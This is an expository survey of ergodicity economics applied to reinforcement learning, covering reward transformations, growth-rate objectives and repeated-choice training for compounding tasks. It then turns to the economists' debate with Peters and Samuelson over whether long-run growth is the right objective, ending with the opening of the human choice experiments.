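Yao and Sun (2020), in *An exact solution in Markov decision process with multiplicative rewards*, solve a control problem in which an agent tries to hold a noisy system near zero. With additive rewards, the best policy is the same regardless of the amount of noise. Yao and Sun regard this as a defect and propose multiplying the rewards instead, which makes the best policy depend on the noise.

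In a one-step example, the system starts at distance s from zero, the agent moves it toward zero by a, and noise with variance 0.5 then moves it again. The two rewards are exp(−a²) for the effort and exp(−s′²) for the final distance s′. The expected logarithm of their product is highest when the agent corrects half of the distance, with or without noise. The expected product is highest when the agent corrects only a third, because it gives extra weight to the cases in which the noise happens to push the system back. A policy that depends on the noise is therefore not better in itself, since in this example the dependence makes the agent rely on luck.

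### Learning a transformation from a recorded run

The logarithm is the right transformation only when rewards compound, and a learning agent usually lacks this information. Baumann and colleagues therefore estimate the transformation from data in four steps.

1. Run a policy and record the accumulated reward R after every step.
2. For each step, compute the logarithm of the squared change in R and plot it against R. Fit a smooth curve with LOESS, a method that fits a simple curve to the neighbouring points at each place.
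3. Undo the logarithm to get m(u), the typical squared change when the accumulated reward is u. Then compute the transformation h(R), the integral of 1/√m(u) up to R.
4. Train the agent with h(R_t) − h(R_(t−1)) as its reward.

Ergodicity economics derives this rule for continuous dynamics: the slope of the transformation is inversely proportional to the size of the fluctuations. When the player stakes everything in the coin game, each squared change is 0.25 or 0.16 times R², so √m(u) is proportional to u and the integral is a logarithm. With fixed stakes of $50 and $40, m(u) is constant and h is a straight line, so the agent would maximise expected dollars, as it should.

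The method uses only the size of the changes and doesn't check whether the drift meets the condition for a transformation to exist. It also uses the squared change in place of the variance, because the average change may vary along the run.

On the coin game, Baumann and colleagues recorded one run at full stake, learned the reward transformation from it, and trained PPO on the transformed reward. Over 100 test runs, the median result was about 17,500 and the mean about 957,000. The median was higher than with the exact logarithm, and only differences between training runs can explain this.

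For harder tasks, they combined the method with REINFORCE, an algorithm that plays a whole episode before updating the policy. In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and in the reacher task, it moves a two-part robot arm to a target. To measure robustness, they changed the equipment between training and testing.

| Task | Change for the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Pole length from 0.5 to 1, episodes from 100 steps to 200 | Slightly better than standard REINFORCE, and closer to the maximum of 200 |
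| Reacher | One arm segment from 1 to 1.5 | Transformed version still worked; standard REINFORCE scored close to the minimum |

These are averages over five training runs, and they say little about compounding. In cart-pole, the agent earns one point for every step the pole stays up. The squared changes are all 1, so the learned transformation should be a straight line, which leaves the reward as it was apart from a constant factor. The small gain must have another cause, perhaps chance or some other difference between the two programs. (The printed pseudocode also lacks the inverse square root in step 3, so it can't be exactly what they ran.)

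The reacher's reward is different because the penalties shrink as the arm gets closer to the target. Dividing each reward by its typical size makes the small late penalties count for more, which may make learning easier whether or not anything grows. Baumann and colleagues suggest that steadier rewards should be easier to optimise with gradient-based algorithms. Rescaling the reward produced a large gain on the reacher, but this isn't evidence that the agent had been optimising the wrong average.

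### The link to risk-sensitive learning

Researchers in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning also transform rewards, most often with an exponential function. Baumann and colleagues write it as β exp(βR), where a negative β makes the agent cautious and a positive β makes it bold. They find that this function is an ergodicity transformation when the return is a logarithmic function of time. For positive β, the return grows more and more slowly. For negative β, it would have to become infinite in finite time, as wealth does for utility functions with relative risk aversion above 1.

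They tried the exponential transformation on the coin game with several values of β. With positive β the numbers became too large for the computer, and with negative β the agent always learned to stake nothing. Exponential utility is poorly suited to compounding because its best stake is a fixed dollar amount, whatever the agent's wealth. For a single toss with β = −0.01, that amount is about $25, which is the growth-optimal 25% of wealth for an agent with $100 but only 2.5% for one with $1,000. With β = −1, it is about 25 cents.

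Exponential utility turns a sum of rewards into a product. If an agent collects rewards w_1, w_2 and so on and values their sum w at 1 − 2^(−cw), then 2^(−cw) is the product of the factors 2^(−cw_1), 2^(−cw_2) and so on. Baier and colleagues point out that such a cautious agent therefore minimises an expected product, and that their algorithms apply to it.

Another common approach subtracts a penalty for variance from the expected reward. Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, observe that under multiplicative dynamics this roughly maximises the time-average growth rate. The penalty's weight must be one half, as in mu − sigma²/2, and the mean and variance must be those of proportional gains.

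### Mixing expected reward with a growth estimate

The transformation method has to record a run before it can train. Sheng and Baumann wanted an algorithm that updates as it goes, so they add an estimate of growth to the usual objective. Their agent maximises

(1 − λ) × (expected discounted reward) + λ × G,

where G is the time-average growth rate and λ, between 0 and 1, sets its weight. They estimate G from the last N rewards with what they call a modified geometric mean. If S is the sum of those rewards, the estimate is

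Ĝ = sign(S) × |S|^(1/N).

The sign keeps the formula usable when the sum is negative.

Sheng and Baumann build this into multi-step Q-learning, which keeps an estimate q(s, a) of how good it is to take action a in state s. The agent takes N steps, then computes the discounted sum of the N rewards and Ĝ. The learning signal for the window is (1 − λ) times the sum plus λ(1 − γ^N) times Ĝ. The factor 1 − γ^N is included because the agent receives a growth term in every window, and the discounted factors add up to 1 over an endless run. The algorithm then adds the discounted value of the best action in the state the agent has reached, and moves q(s, a) part of the way toward the total. Windows can overlap or follow one another. Sheng and Baumann prove that the update converges if the agent knows G exactly, but the proof doesn't cover Ĝ.

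They compared the method with ordinary multi-step Q-learning on two tasks, with 100 test episodes for each value of λ. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, every non-zero λ beat the baseline with N = 2. In Cart-Pole, most values beat it with N = 5. Both the median and the mean improved. According to the survey, the method also learns a winning policy on the coin game with λ = 1.

### What the modified geometric mean measures

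A growth rate compares wealth at the end of a window with wealth at the start. Ĝ depends only on the difference between these two values, so it can't be used to distinguish fast growth from slow growth.

| Two-round window | Sum of rewards | Ĝ with N = 2 | Growth rate per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 becomes $110 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.048 |
| The same, counted in cents | 1,000 | 31.6 | 0.048 |
| $1,000 becomes $1,010 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.005 |

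Multiplying all rewards by 100 multiplies the expected reward by 100 but Ĝ only by 10, so the choice of units changes the balance between the two parts of the objective. For example, an agent in the coin game might give equal weight to the expected reward of one two-round window and to the expected value of Ĝ. If it has $100, its best stake is all of it when rewards are measured in dollars, but about 0.40 of it when they are measured in hundreds of dollars.

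With Ĝ alone, units don't matter and the formula does surprisingly well. The expected value of Ĝ over one two-round window is highest at a stake of about 0.32, which achieves 92% of the maximum growth rate. If the agent also counts later windows, with a discount factor of 0.99 per round, the best constant stake rises to about 0.40, which achieves 64% of the maximum. These results are consistent with the survey's finding that the agent learns to win.

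Under additive dynamics, the long-run growth rate is the average reward per step, which Ĝ does not measure. An agent that earns 1 point per step has a Ĝ of 5^(1/5) = 1.38 over five steps, and one that earns 2 points per step has 1.58, so doubling the true rate raises the estimate by only 15%. The difference shrinks with longer windows, because Ĝ tends to 1 for any steady positive income as N increases. For compounding rewards, Ĝ tends to e^g if wealth grows, but to −1 if wealth shrinks, no matter how fast.

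The root also changes the agent's attitude to risk. It is concave when the sum of rewards is positive, which favours caution, and convex when the sum is negative, which favours risk. With N = 2, a certain loss of 50 scores −7.07, while an even chance of losing 100 or nothing scores −5 on average, so the agent prefers the gamble even though both have the same expected loss. An agent meant to avoid ruin would therefore take more risk when it is losing.

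So the gains on the benchmarks need an explanation other than long-run growth. Cart-Pole gives +1 for every step the pole stays up and −1 when it falls, and these rewards don't compound. Almost every five-step window has a sum of 5 and a Ĝ of 1.38, so the mixture is close to the original reward on a smaller scale. In Lunar Lander, the reward depends on fuel use and the angle of the craft, among other things, and taking a root shrinks large rewards relative to small ones. Rescaling rewards or shrinking the large ones can make a learning algorithm more stable. Testing whether growth contributes to the gains would require a comparison with a plain rescaled or capped reward.

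The Lunar Lander comparison may also mix the effect of the method with the effect of the windows. Sheng and Baumann describe the baseline as using overlapping windows, but their own method used separate windows in that task. They don't say how many separately trained agents produced the results.

### Repeating the choice within one episode

Verbruggen and colleagues change the training without changing the reward. In their simplest task, the agent chooses between a safe action, which multiplies its wealth by a known factor, and a risky one, which multiplies it by a small factor with probability p and by a large factor otherwise. Normal training has one choice per episode, but theirs has M choices in a row, with wealth carrying over from each to the next.

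Suppose the safe factor is 1 and the risky factors are those of the coin game, 0.6 and 1.5. An agent that maximises expected wealth switches to the safe action when 0.6p + 1.5(1 − p) falls below 1, at

p = (1.5 − 1)/(1.5 − 0.6) = 0.556.

An agent that maximises growth switches when p ln 0.6 + (1 − p) ln 1.5 falls below zero, at

p = ln 1.5/(ln 1.5 − ln 0.6) = 0.443.

Between these values, including at p = 0.5, the two criteria lead to different choices, and the value of p at which a trained agent switches indicates which criterion it follows.

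Verbruggen and colleagues used a safe factor of 1.2 and risky factors of 0.5 and 2, which give switching points of 0.533 and 0.368. They trained 40 agents for each setting with a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table. With one choice per episode, the agents switched near 0.533. As M increased, the switching point moved toward 0.368.

They also trained agents to choose what fraction of their wealth to stake on a bet that triples the stake with probability p and otherwise returns a fifth of it. The growth-optimal fraction is 1.75p − 0.5, limited to the range 0 to 1. At p = 0.5 it is 0.375, while an agent that maximises expected wealth would stake everything. Each agent picked one fraction, the program applied it M times, and the reward was the total gain, W_M − W_0. With M = 1, the agents learned to bet all or nothing. With up to 20 repetitions, the agents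 came close to the growth-optimal fraction.

This result is puzzling because the reward is still the raw gain. At p = 0.5, the expected wealth after M rounds is (1 + 0.6f)^M times the starting amount, so staking everything (f = 1) maximizes it for every M. Repetition strengthens the incentive to stake everything. After 20 rounds, expected wealth is about 12,000 times the starting amount at full stake and 58 times at the growth-optimal stake.

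Verbruggen and colleagues explain that typical outcomes dominate what an agent experiences in long episodes, because very lucky runs become rare. But episodes of 20 rounds are too short for this. If an agent staked everything in every round of their 100,000 training episodes, about 18 episodes would have 18 wins and about two would have 19. Together these would bring the average to thousands of times the starting amount, so an agent that simply averaged its gains would still stake everything.

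The training method probably matters more. The networks learn with a loss function that squares small errors but counts large errors only in proportion to their size. Squaring errors pulls an estimate toward the mean, while counting them in proportion pulls it toward the median, which follows the time-average growth rate in a compounding game. The optimiser also limits how far a single update can move the network, so one huge gain can't outweigh many ordinary losses. In the simplest task, rewards are small when M = 1 and the estimate follows the mean, but as M increases, large errors dominate and pull it toward the median.

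If this is right, the method works because the algorithm estimates expected wealth badly, and a better estimator or much more training could bring back the ruinous policy. The PPO agent of Baumann and colleagues also learned from raw gains over 100,000 episodes, and its policy lost money in the typical run. When rewards are known to compound, changing the reward is a more reliable way to get the growth-optimal policy.

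### Which tasks have the problem

Baumann and colleagues prove in the survey that the time and ensemble averages of the reward are equal in the long run under fairly mild conditions. The proof requires finitely many states, a reward that depends only on the action and the change of state, and a process that settles into the same stable pattern of visits from any starting point. The coin game doesn't meet these conditions because its rewards depend on accumulated wealth.

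Some tasks have a state that the agent can never leave. For example, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses a point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, and the safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns 89 points per trip on average and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route is eventually destroyed.

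Here an agent that maximizes expected total reward chooses correctly if it looks far enough ahead. Over n trips, the expected total is 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^n) points for the direct route and 80n for the safe route, so the safe route is ahead from the 23rd trip on. The mistake comes from judging one trip at a time. In the coin game, by contrast, a longer horizon only makes the expected value more misleading. Cart-pole is like the route example because an episode ends when the pole falls, so a gain on it doesn't show that an algorithm can handle compounding.

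### Open problems

So far, researchers have tested all three methods only on simple tasks. According to the survey, the algorithm learns the transformation separately from the policy, and the transformation depends only on the accumulated reward, though in a complex task it should probably also vary with the state and action. The mixed objective works only with a finite set of actions, and the user has to choose λ and the window length N. Repeated choices require the agent to learn how states change, which is hard in complex environments.

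Verbruggen and colleagues found one such difficulty when they trained a single agent for all values of p instead of one agent for each value. Training was harder to stabilise and needed more and longer episodes. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt to changing environments from recent experience without retraining, cites their work.

The choice of discount factor is also unsettled. It has no effect on the best stake in the coin game with log rewards, but it matters when an action now changes the growth rates available later, as when switching to a better investment costs money. Researchers also have no agreed measure of how far a task departs from ergodicity, so it is hard to say which standard benchmarks would reveal that an agent is pursuing the wrong average.

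## Whether long-run growth is the right objective

A designer who rewards a learning agent for changes in log wealth has chosen time-average growth as the agent's objective. Theorems about growth show what follows from that choice, but not whether the objective is a good one. Economists have argued about whether it is since the 1960s. Since 2019, when Peters published his criticism of economics in *Nature Physics*, they have also argued about whether their discipline rests on a mistake. *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* (Rao, 2021) lists replies to Peters in a journal, on blogs and on social media.

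### The case for growth

The main argument for growth rests on Breiman's theorem that, with probability one, a growth-optimal player eventually gets ahead of anyone with a different constant stake and stays ahead forever. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) quotes the portfolio theorist Harry Markowitz, who thought it an "unobjectionable use of language" to say that such a player does better in the long run. Markowitz added that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay soon need not choose the growth-optimal portfolio.

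Peters and Adamou write in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* that expected utility is "often of no relevance" to the person deciding, who lives through only one run.

Peters also objects that the choice of utility function is arbitrary and "can be abused to justify reckless behaviour". Someone who stakes everything on every toss of the coin can defend this by declaring that their utility equals their wealth. Peters and Gell-Mann call the theory circular, because an economist infers a person's utility function from their choices and then derives the same choices from it. A growth rate depends on the game and not on the player, so maximizing it leads everyone who faces the same game to the same choice.

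### Almost surely ahead

Paul Samuelson accepted that the growth-optimal player almost surely wins, but denied that this settles what anyone else should do. His 1971 article *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* criticises the belief that maximising the geometric mean in a long game comes close to maximising expected utility, whatever the utility function. He repeated the argument in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), granting that the log maximiser will, with probability approaching one, "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

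In the coin game, the player who stakes everything is ahead of the growth-optimal player only 4.4% of the time after 100 rounds, but has an expected wealth of 131.5 times the starting amount, compared with 3.46 times for the growth-optimal player. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount therefore prefers to stake everything. The likelihood of finishing behind is no reason for them to switch, because the expected value already includes the 95.6% of runs in which they do.

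People with different attitudes to risk value the same game differently. A person with constant relative risk aversion A gets utility W^(1−A)/(1−A) from final wealth W, or ln W if A = 1. For each A, the table gives the certain sum that a person with a starting wealth of 1 would value as highly as 100 rounds of the game.

| Stake | A = 0 | A = ½ | A = 1 | A = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.86 | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.36 |
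| 0.25 | 3.46 | 2.54 | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 11.8 | 3.46 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 131.5 | 0.94 | 0.005 | 0.0000002 |

The person with A = ½ does best by staking exactly 0.5, a stake at which wealth has no long-run growth. For the person with A = 2, staking 0.25 is exactly as good as not playing, however many rounds there are, because each round multiplies 1/W by 8/9 or 10/9, which average 1. This person's best stake is about 0.125.

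Ziemba, who has long recommended the growth-optimal rule to investors, agrees that Samuelson's points are correct in theory. He replies that maximising the expected value of one utility function doesn't maximise that of a different one, so the logarithm isn't unusual in this respect. Toda, who rejects ergodicity economics, considers Samuelson's objection valid for anyone who accepts expected utility theory but unconvincing to anyone who doesn't. Peters denies that A is a matter of taste, so he wouldn't agree that the four columns describe four reasonable people.

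Samuelson also stressed that no run is long enough to make growth-optimal betting safe. Ziemba illustrates this with a simulation of 700 bets, each of which returns $1.14 on average per dollar staked, with odds between 1-1 and 5-1. A growth-optimal bettor started with $1,000 in each of 1,000 trials. The median trial ended with $17,269, and 166 trials ended with more than $100,000. But 130 trials ended with $1,000 or less, and the worst ended with $18. When the bettor staked half the growth-optimal amount, only 46 trials failed to end ahead and the worst ended with $145, but the median fell to $8,043.

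### A lunchtime bet

Samuelson's argument began with a coin toss he offered some lunch colleagues, which paid $200 if they won and cost them $100 if they lost. One colleague refused but said he would take 100 such bets. According to The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?*, Samuelson understood the refusal but was irked by the willingness to take 100.

The colleague had a point about the odds, since over 100 tosses the expected gain is $5,000 and the chance of losing money is about one in 2,300. But the largest possible loss grows from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson's 1963 article *Risk and Uncertainty* argues that the probability of a gain isn't enough to judge a gamble by. It proves that a person who maximises expected utility, and who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to, must also refuse the series. The proof works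 backwards from the last toss. Whatever has happened in the first 99 tosses, this person would rather skip the last one, so 99 tosses are better than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none.

The theorem is sound, but the growth criterion doesn't support the colleague's refusal of the single bet either. These stakes are fixed in dollars, so the dynamics are additive, and someone who maximises long-run growth takes the single bet as well as the series. Logarithmic utility also accepts the single bet for anyone with more than $200. Someone with $10,000 would need a risk aversion of about 48 to refuse it. By Merton's formula, that person would put only about 1% of their money in shares whose return exceeds the safe rate by 2 percentage points with 20% volatility. The curvature of a utility function for money therefore poorly explains why people turn down small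 bets. *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020), a post on a statistics blog that sides with the economists, calls the textbook account of risk aversion "just wrong" for this reason among others, and adds that sensible economists know it.

Judging policies by which one is more likely to come out ahead has a further problem in short games, because the comparison can go in a circle. Suppose three investments each have three equally likely payoffs: A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. If their outcomes are independent, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Ranking by long-run growth rate can't go in a circle, because each rate is a single number. The argument that the growth-optimal player almost surely wins is therefore strongest in an endless game and weakest over the handful of rounds that many real decisions involve.

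### Does a long horizon favour the logarithm?

Many people suspect that time itself resolves the dispute, and that anyone with enough rounds ahead of them should move towards the growth-optimal stake. For utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, this is false. In Merton's portfolio problem, the log wealth of an investor with a share l in the risky asset is normally distributed with mean mT and variance sigma²l²T, where m is the time-average growth rate, r + (mu − r)l − sigma²l²/2. The expected value of W_T^(1−A) is then exp((1 − A)mT + ½(1 − A)²sigma²l²T). Taking the logarithm and dividing by (1 − A)T leaves

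r + (mu − r)l − A·sigma²l²/2,

in which T no longer appears. Merton's share, (mu − r)/(A·sigma²), is therefore the best one for an investor with one year to go and for an investor with fifty. With a drift of 5%, a safe rate of 3% and a volatility of 20%, it is 50% for A = 1 and 25% for A = 2. The investor with A = 2 never drifts towards 50%, although the chance of falling behind the growth-optimal investor rises towards one as the years pass.

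Some writers tried to justify the logarithmic objective in another way. Log wealth comes to look like a bell curve after many rounds, so they hoped an investor would need to know only its mean and variance. Merton and Samuelson (1972) reject this in *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1974. The coin game illustrates the problem. At full stake, the fitted bell curve already overstates expected wealth after 100 rounds, and the error grows to a factor of about 33 after 1,000. This objection is mathematical, but it applies only to the shortcut, which Breiman's theorems don't use.

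Ziemba reports that Merton and Samuelson also complained that a criterion defined by a limit as time goes to infinity isn't an expected utility. He answers with a 1993 paper by David Luenberger, who started from preferences over endless sequences of wealth. Luenberger found that a person who doesn't care about changes to any finite number of entries in the sequence should look at the expected logarithm, or in some cases at a trade-off between the logarithm's mean and variance. That gives growth a foundation, but few people could accept the premise, which implies not caring what happens to their wealth in the first thousand years.

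Eden and colleagues narrow the gap between the two camps by proving that, over a long horizon, an investor with constant relative risk aversion chooses a portfolio that would be growth-optimal under different probabilities, unless A = 1. In the coin game, the person with A = ½ stakes half their wealth, which is what a growth maximiser would stake if the coin landed heads 55.6% of the time. The person with A = 2 acts as if it landed heads 47.2% of the time, and the person with A = 1 uses the true 50%. An advocate of growth can use this to criticise the other two, since the law of large numbers almost guarantees a share of heads near 50%. An expected-utility maximiser can answer that they know the coin is fair but care more about some outcomes than others.

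The result doesn't extend to every utility function. Eden and colleagues also study people for whom ruin is infinitely bad and riches are infinitely good, such as someone who values wealth at W − 1/W. By their method, such a person looks for the stake with the highest expected wealth among those at which the fear of ruin doesn't outweigh the hope of riches. In the coin game, expected utility after T rounds is

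(1 + 0.05f)^T × (1 − 1/(1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²)^T),

which is positive only when f is between 0 and 0.5. The best stake is about 0.25 for a single round and 0.40 for 100 rounds, and it approaches 0.5 as T grows. For this person a longer horizon does change the best stake, but away from the growth-optimal one and towards the stake at which wealth stops growing.

### What expected utility assumes

Peters's claim that economics assumes ergodicity is hard to reconcile with the usual foundation of expected utility theory, which doesn't mention time. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated axioms about a person's preferences among gambles. The person can compare any two gambles, and their preferences never form a circle. If they prefer A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to them as B (continuity). If they prefer X to Y, they also prefer a lottery between X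 and some other prize to the same lottery between Y and that prize (independence). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some function of the outcomes. The expected value comes from the independence axiom and doesn't depend on anyone playing many times or sharing with anyone else.

The main reply to Peters in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) is that expected utility concerns a choice between probability distributions, which may be one person's single choice. Nobody needs to receive the average utility, and there may be no outcome that gives it. Every decision under uncertainty involves thinking about outcomes that won't happen, and this doesn't require a belief in parallel universes. Doctor and colleagues add that it is Peters's own theory that needs an ergodicity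 assumption. *Ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility* (Quiggin, 2020) similarly contrasts expected utility, which begins with preferences over uncertainty at one point in time, with Peters's approach, which begins with how things evolve.

The economists are right on this point. A person can reject the independence condition, and many people's choices do violate it, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s, but that is a different criticism from Peters's. Farmer notes that a person with logarithmic utility would already hesitate to stake everything on the coin, so explaining the refusal doesn't require a new theory. Peters's objection does apply to people who advise others to maximise expected dollars in a compounding game, as some textbooks have done.

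Growth maximisers violate the continuity condition whenever a gamble can leave them with nothing. Total loss has a growth rate of minus infinity, so they would rather keep what they have than accept any chance of total loss, however small, for a large gain. *Expected Growth Criterion* (Lawson, 2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions on preferences for a person to maximise time-average growth, so that economists can see where the approach departs from their models.

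Doctor and colleagues use this sensitivity to extreme losses in an example where a person has $10,000 and faces three rounds of one of two processes.

| | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| Each round multiplies wealth by | 10^(−3), for certain | 10 with probability 0.9999, otherwise 10^(−200,000) |
| Wealth after three rounds | a thousandth of a cent | $10 million with probability 0.9997, otherwise practically nothing |
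| Expected log growth per round | −6.9 | −43.7 |

Process A has the higher growth rate, yet almost everyone would choose B. One defence of the growth objective is that it is meant for long games. Disaster strikes process B about once in 10,000 rounds, so three rounds are far too few for its long-run growth rate to mean anything. In an endless game, A would leave the player with more than B, though both processes eventually destroy any fortune. The example therefore counts against maximising growth in short games but not in long ones.

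The example also counts against logarithmic utility, which ranks the two processes the same way over three rounds, and against every utility function in the same family with A above 1, the range that macroeconomists usually assume. A person with A = ½ picks B. Doctor and colleagues can defend expected utility by choosing a function that treats all sums below a cent as equal, and the same change works for growth. If disaster instead left the player with a millionth of their money, B's growth rate would be +2.3 per round. Growth ranks B lower only when disaster leaves less than about 10^(−40,000) of the player's money.

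They also make two more general objections. The first is that people care about what they can spend along the way as well as their final wealth, so one growth factor can't represent a whole life. The second is that the presence of time everywhere doesn't make every economic question about time, just as the fact that everything consists of molecules doesn't make every subject physics. Both are fair objections to growth as a nearly universal rule, but they don't count against using it for a fund that is left untouched to accumulate.

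### Saving, income and evidence

Toda supports the point about spending with a standard problem. An investor lives through youth, middle age and retirement, has an income in each period, and decides how much to spend and how much of the savings to put in a risky asset. Economic theory has a method for solving this problem given the utility function, the incomes and the returns, but Toda doubts that ergodicity economics does.

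Maximising the growth of wealth is a poor guide to lifetime spending even in a simple case. Suppose there is no risky asset and no interest, and income is 60 in youth, 90 in middle age and nothing in retirement. Someone with the same logarithmic utility of spending in each period, and no impatience, spends 50 in each. Under a rule that maximises the growth of wealth, this person would never spend anything, because spending leaves less wealth to grow. Including spending in the wealth dynamics doesn't fix this. If a person spends a fixed share c of wealth each year, growth falls by c, so the best leverage stays the same and the best c is still zero. Incomes make the problem harder, because wealth that receives both a wage and a proportional return has no ergodicity transformation.

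The growth criterion can guide how someone invests the wealth they have decided to keep, but not how much they should keep. That may be enough for an endowment with a fixed spending rule, but a household also needs a way to decide how much to keep.

Toda's charge that the theory isn't testable is weaker than his title suggests. He points out himself that in Merton's portfolio problem it predicts that everyone holds the share (mu − r)/sigma², which is 50% with the figures above. Expected utility theory predicts only that the share is proportional to this number, since A can differ from person to person. The growth criterion therefore makes the more specific prediction in the one problem where both apply, and data can more easily refute it.

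Expected utility can use one choice to predict another, so it is less empty than Peters and Gell-Mann's charge of circularity implies. A person who holds 25% in the risky asset reveals that A = 2. The theory then predicts that the same person would hold 67% in an asset whose return exceeds the safe rate by 3 percentage points with 15% volatility.

Toda's remaining complaints are about conduct. He lists six warning signs of pseudoscience from Wikipedia and finds them in ergodicity economics. For example, by his count, only three of the 22 papers Peters had published were in journals even remotely related to economics. That count is relevant to how far economists have examined the theory, but not to whether growth is a good objective. In his February 2024 revision, Toda also considers a published exchange between two economists and eleven supporters of ergodicity economics, and finds no method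 in it for the three-period problem.

### Growth with a new justification

Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with a "new metaphysical justification". They argue that growth-optimal approaches are always incompatible with expected utility theory, and that a general theory of decisions under uncertainty must include psychology.

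This seems to contradict the result that, under multiplicative dynamics, a growth maximiser and a person with logarithmic utility choose alike. One way to reconcile the two is to note that early losses can leave the long-run growth rate unchanged. Staking everything for ten rounds of the coin game, then the growth-optimal amount for ever, gives exactly the same time-average growth rate as staking the growth-optimal amount from the start. But for a person with logarithmic utility, those ten rounds are as bad as losing 44.5% of their wealth at once. The long-run growth rate alone therefore gives no reason to avoid the mistake. Someone who wants to avoid it has to care about expected log growth in each round, and needs a reason to do so that doesn't come from the long-run limit.

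In *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) answer a different point. They read Ford and Kay as believing that ergodicity economics operates only where no measurable uncertainty remains, and so evades the real problem. They call this a theoretical misunderstanding and maintain that uncertainty is large where their model operates. They also point to laboratory experiments in which the two theories make different predictions.

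The coin game suggests that the two sides can disagree about how much uncertainty there is because one considers growth rates and the other considers wealth. At the growth-optimal stake, the standard deviation of a run's growth rate shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, but that of log wealth grows, from 1.1 after 100 rounds to 11.2 after 10,000. By then, a run one standard deviation above the median in log wealth is about 70,000 times as rich as the median run. The reply is therefore correct about wealth, but the growing certainty of the growth rate is not a reason to ignore how widely wealth varies.

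In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay (2024) respond that the eleven misread their paper and conclude that their criticism remains unanswered. They have the better case on whether people should pursue long-run growth. A single run eventually reveals the growth rate, but a person still needs a reason to make growth the objective. Samuelson's opponents had the same gap in their argument half a century earlier. Ford and Kay's objection doesn't challenge the theorems, and it leaves open whether people do in fact pursue growth.

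### Small contributions to a large cause

Some people have good reason to value money almost linearly, and the growth-optimal stake is too cautious for them. Suppose a donor has $100,000 for a cause that receives $10 billion a year from many people, and can stake the money on the coin before giving it. Winning would add $50,000 to the cause's total and losing would remove $40,000, changes of 0.0005% and 0.0004%. Even the logarithm of the total is almost linear over changes this small, so the donor should maximize expected value by staking everything.

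A growth maximiser can agree, if the relevant wealth is the whole cause's, not the donor's. The growth-optimal stake is a quarter of the cause's $10 billion, and the donor's $100,000 is far below that. But this holds only if the donors' bets are independent and the winnings reach the cause soon. If everyone bets all their money on the same coin, the total rises by 50% or falls by 40%, so each donor should stake only a quarter of their money. If a thousand donors each keep betting their own money for decades without pooling it, their combined wealth keeps up with the expected value for only about 72 rounds.

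The argument from small contributions fails when a bet puts everything at stake. A comment in *Exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism*, a discussion on a charitable-giving forum, describes a bet that doubles the total amount of happiness with probability 51% and otherwise leaves none. With linear utility, the bet is worth 1.02 times the present total, so a person accepts it every time it is offered. After ten such bets, the expected total has risen by 22%, but the chance that any happiness is left is about one in 840. With square-root utility, a single bet is worth 0.72 against a present value of 1, so the person declines. The commenter adds that some utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, dislike this answer because it implies that saving further lives matters less and less.

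Eden and colleagues mention, without taking a side, that the philosopher Jeffrey Russell regards people whose choices depend on negligible chances of enormous rewards as fanatics. A growth criterion avoids such fanaticism, which is part of its appeal in these discussions. Ford, who has commented on the use of ergodicity economics in ethics, replies that avoiding a paradox isn't enough and that the criterion also needs a positive justification.

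The growth criterion can also be too cautious. Suppose the chance of losing everything in each bet is one in a million instead of 49%, and only ten bets remain. Someone who takes all ten has a 99.999% chance of multiplying their total by 1,024. A person who follows the growth criterion still declines these bets, because repeatedly staking everything has a growth rate of minus infinity if there is any chance of losing.

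## Experiments on how people choose

Experiments can test whether people maximise long-run growth. If they do, the same person's relative risk aversion A should be 0 (linear utility) when gambles add to wealth and 1 (logarithmic utility) when gambles multiply it. Someone with a fixed taste for risk should instead have the same A for both kinds of gamble. Bonna's slides, *Experiments in ergodicity*, illustrate this with a person whose A is 0.6 for both.

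Researchers infer A from the gambles a person picks. The table shows two choices for someone with 1,000 Danish kroner, using amounts from the first experiment to test the prediction. The two outcomes of each gamble are equally likely.

| | Wide gamble | Narrow gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Additive game | +428 or −321 | +107 or −107 |
| Average gain | 53.5 kroner | 0 |
| Average change in log wealth | −0.015 | −0.006 |
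| Multiplicative game | × 2.24 or × 0.45 | × 1.50 or × 0.82 |
| Average gain | 343 kroner | 157 kroner |
| Average change in log wealth | 0 | +0.10 |

A person with linear utility picks the wide gamble in both the additive and the multiplicative game, and a person with logarithmic utility picks the narrow one in both. A growth maximiser picks the wide gamble in the additive game and the narrow one in the multiplicative game.

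### The Copenhagen experiment

Meder, Rabe and colleagues reported the first test in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021). Peters was not involved, but before the results came out he wrote in a post, *The Copenhagen experiment*, that the test might show whether ergodicity economics or expected utility theory was right.

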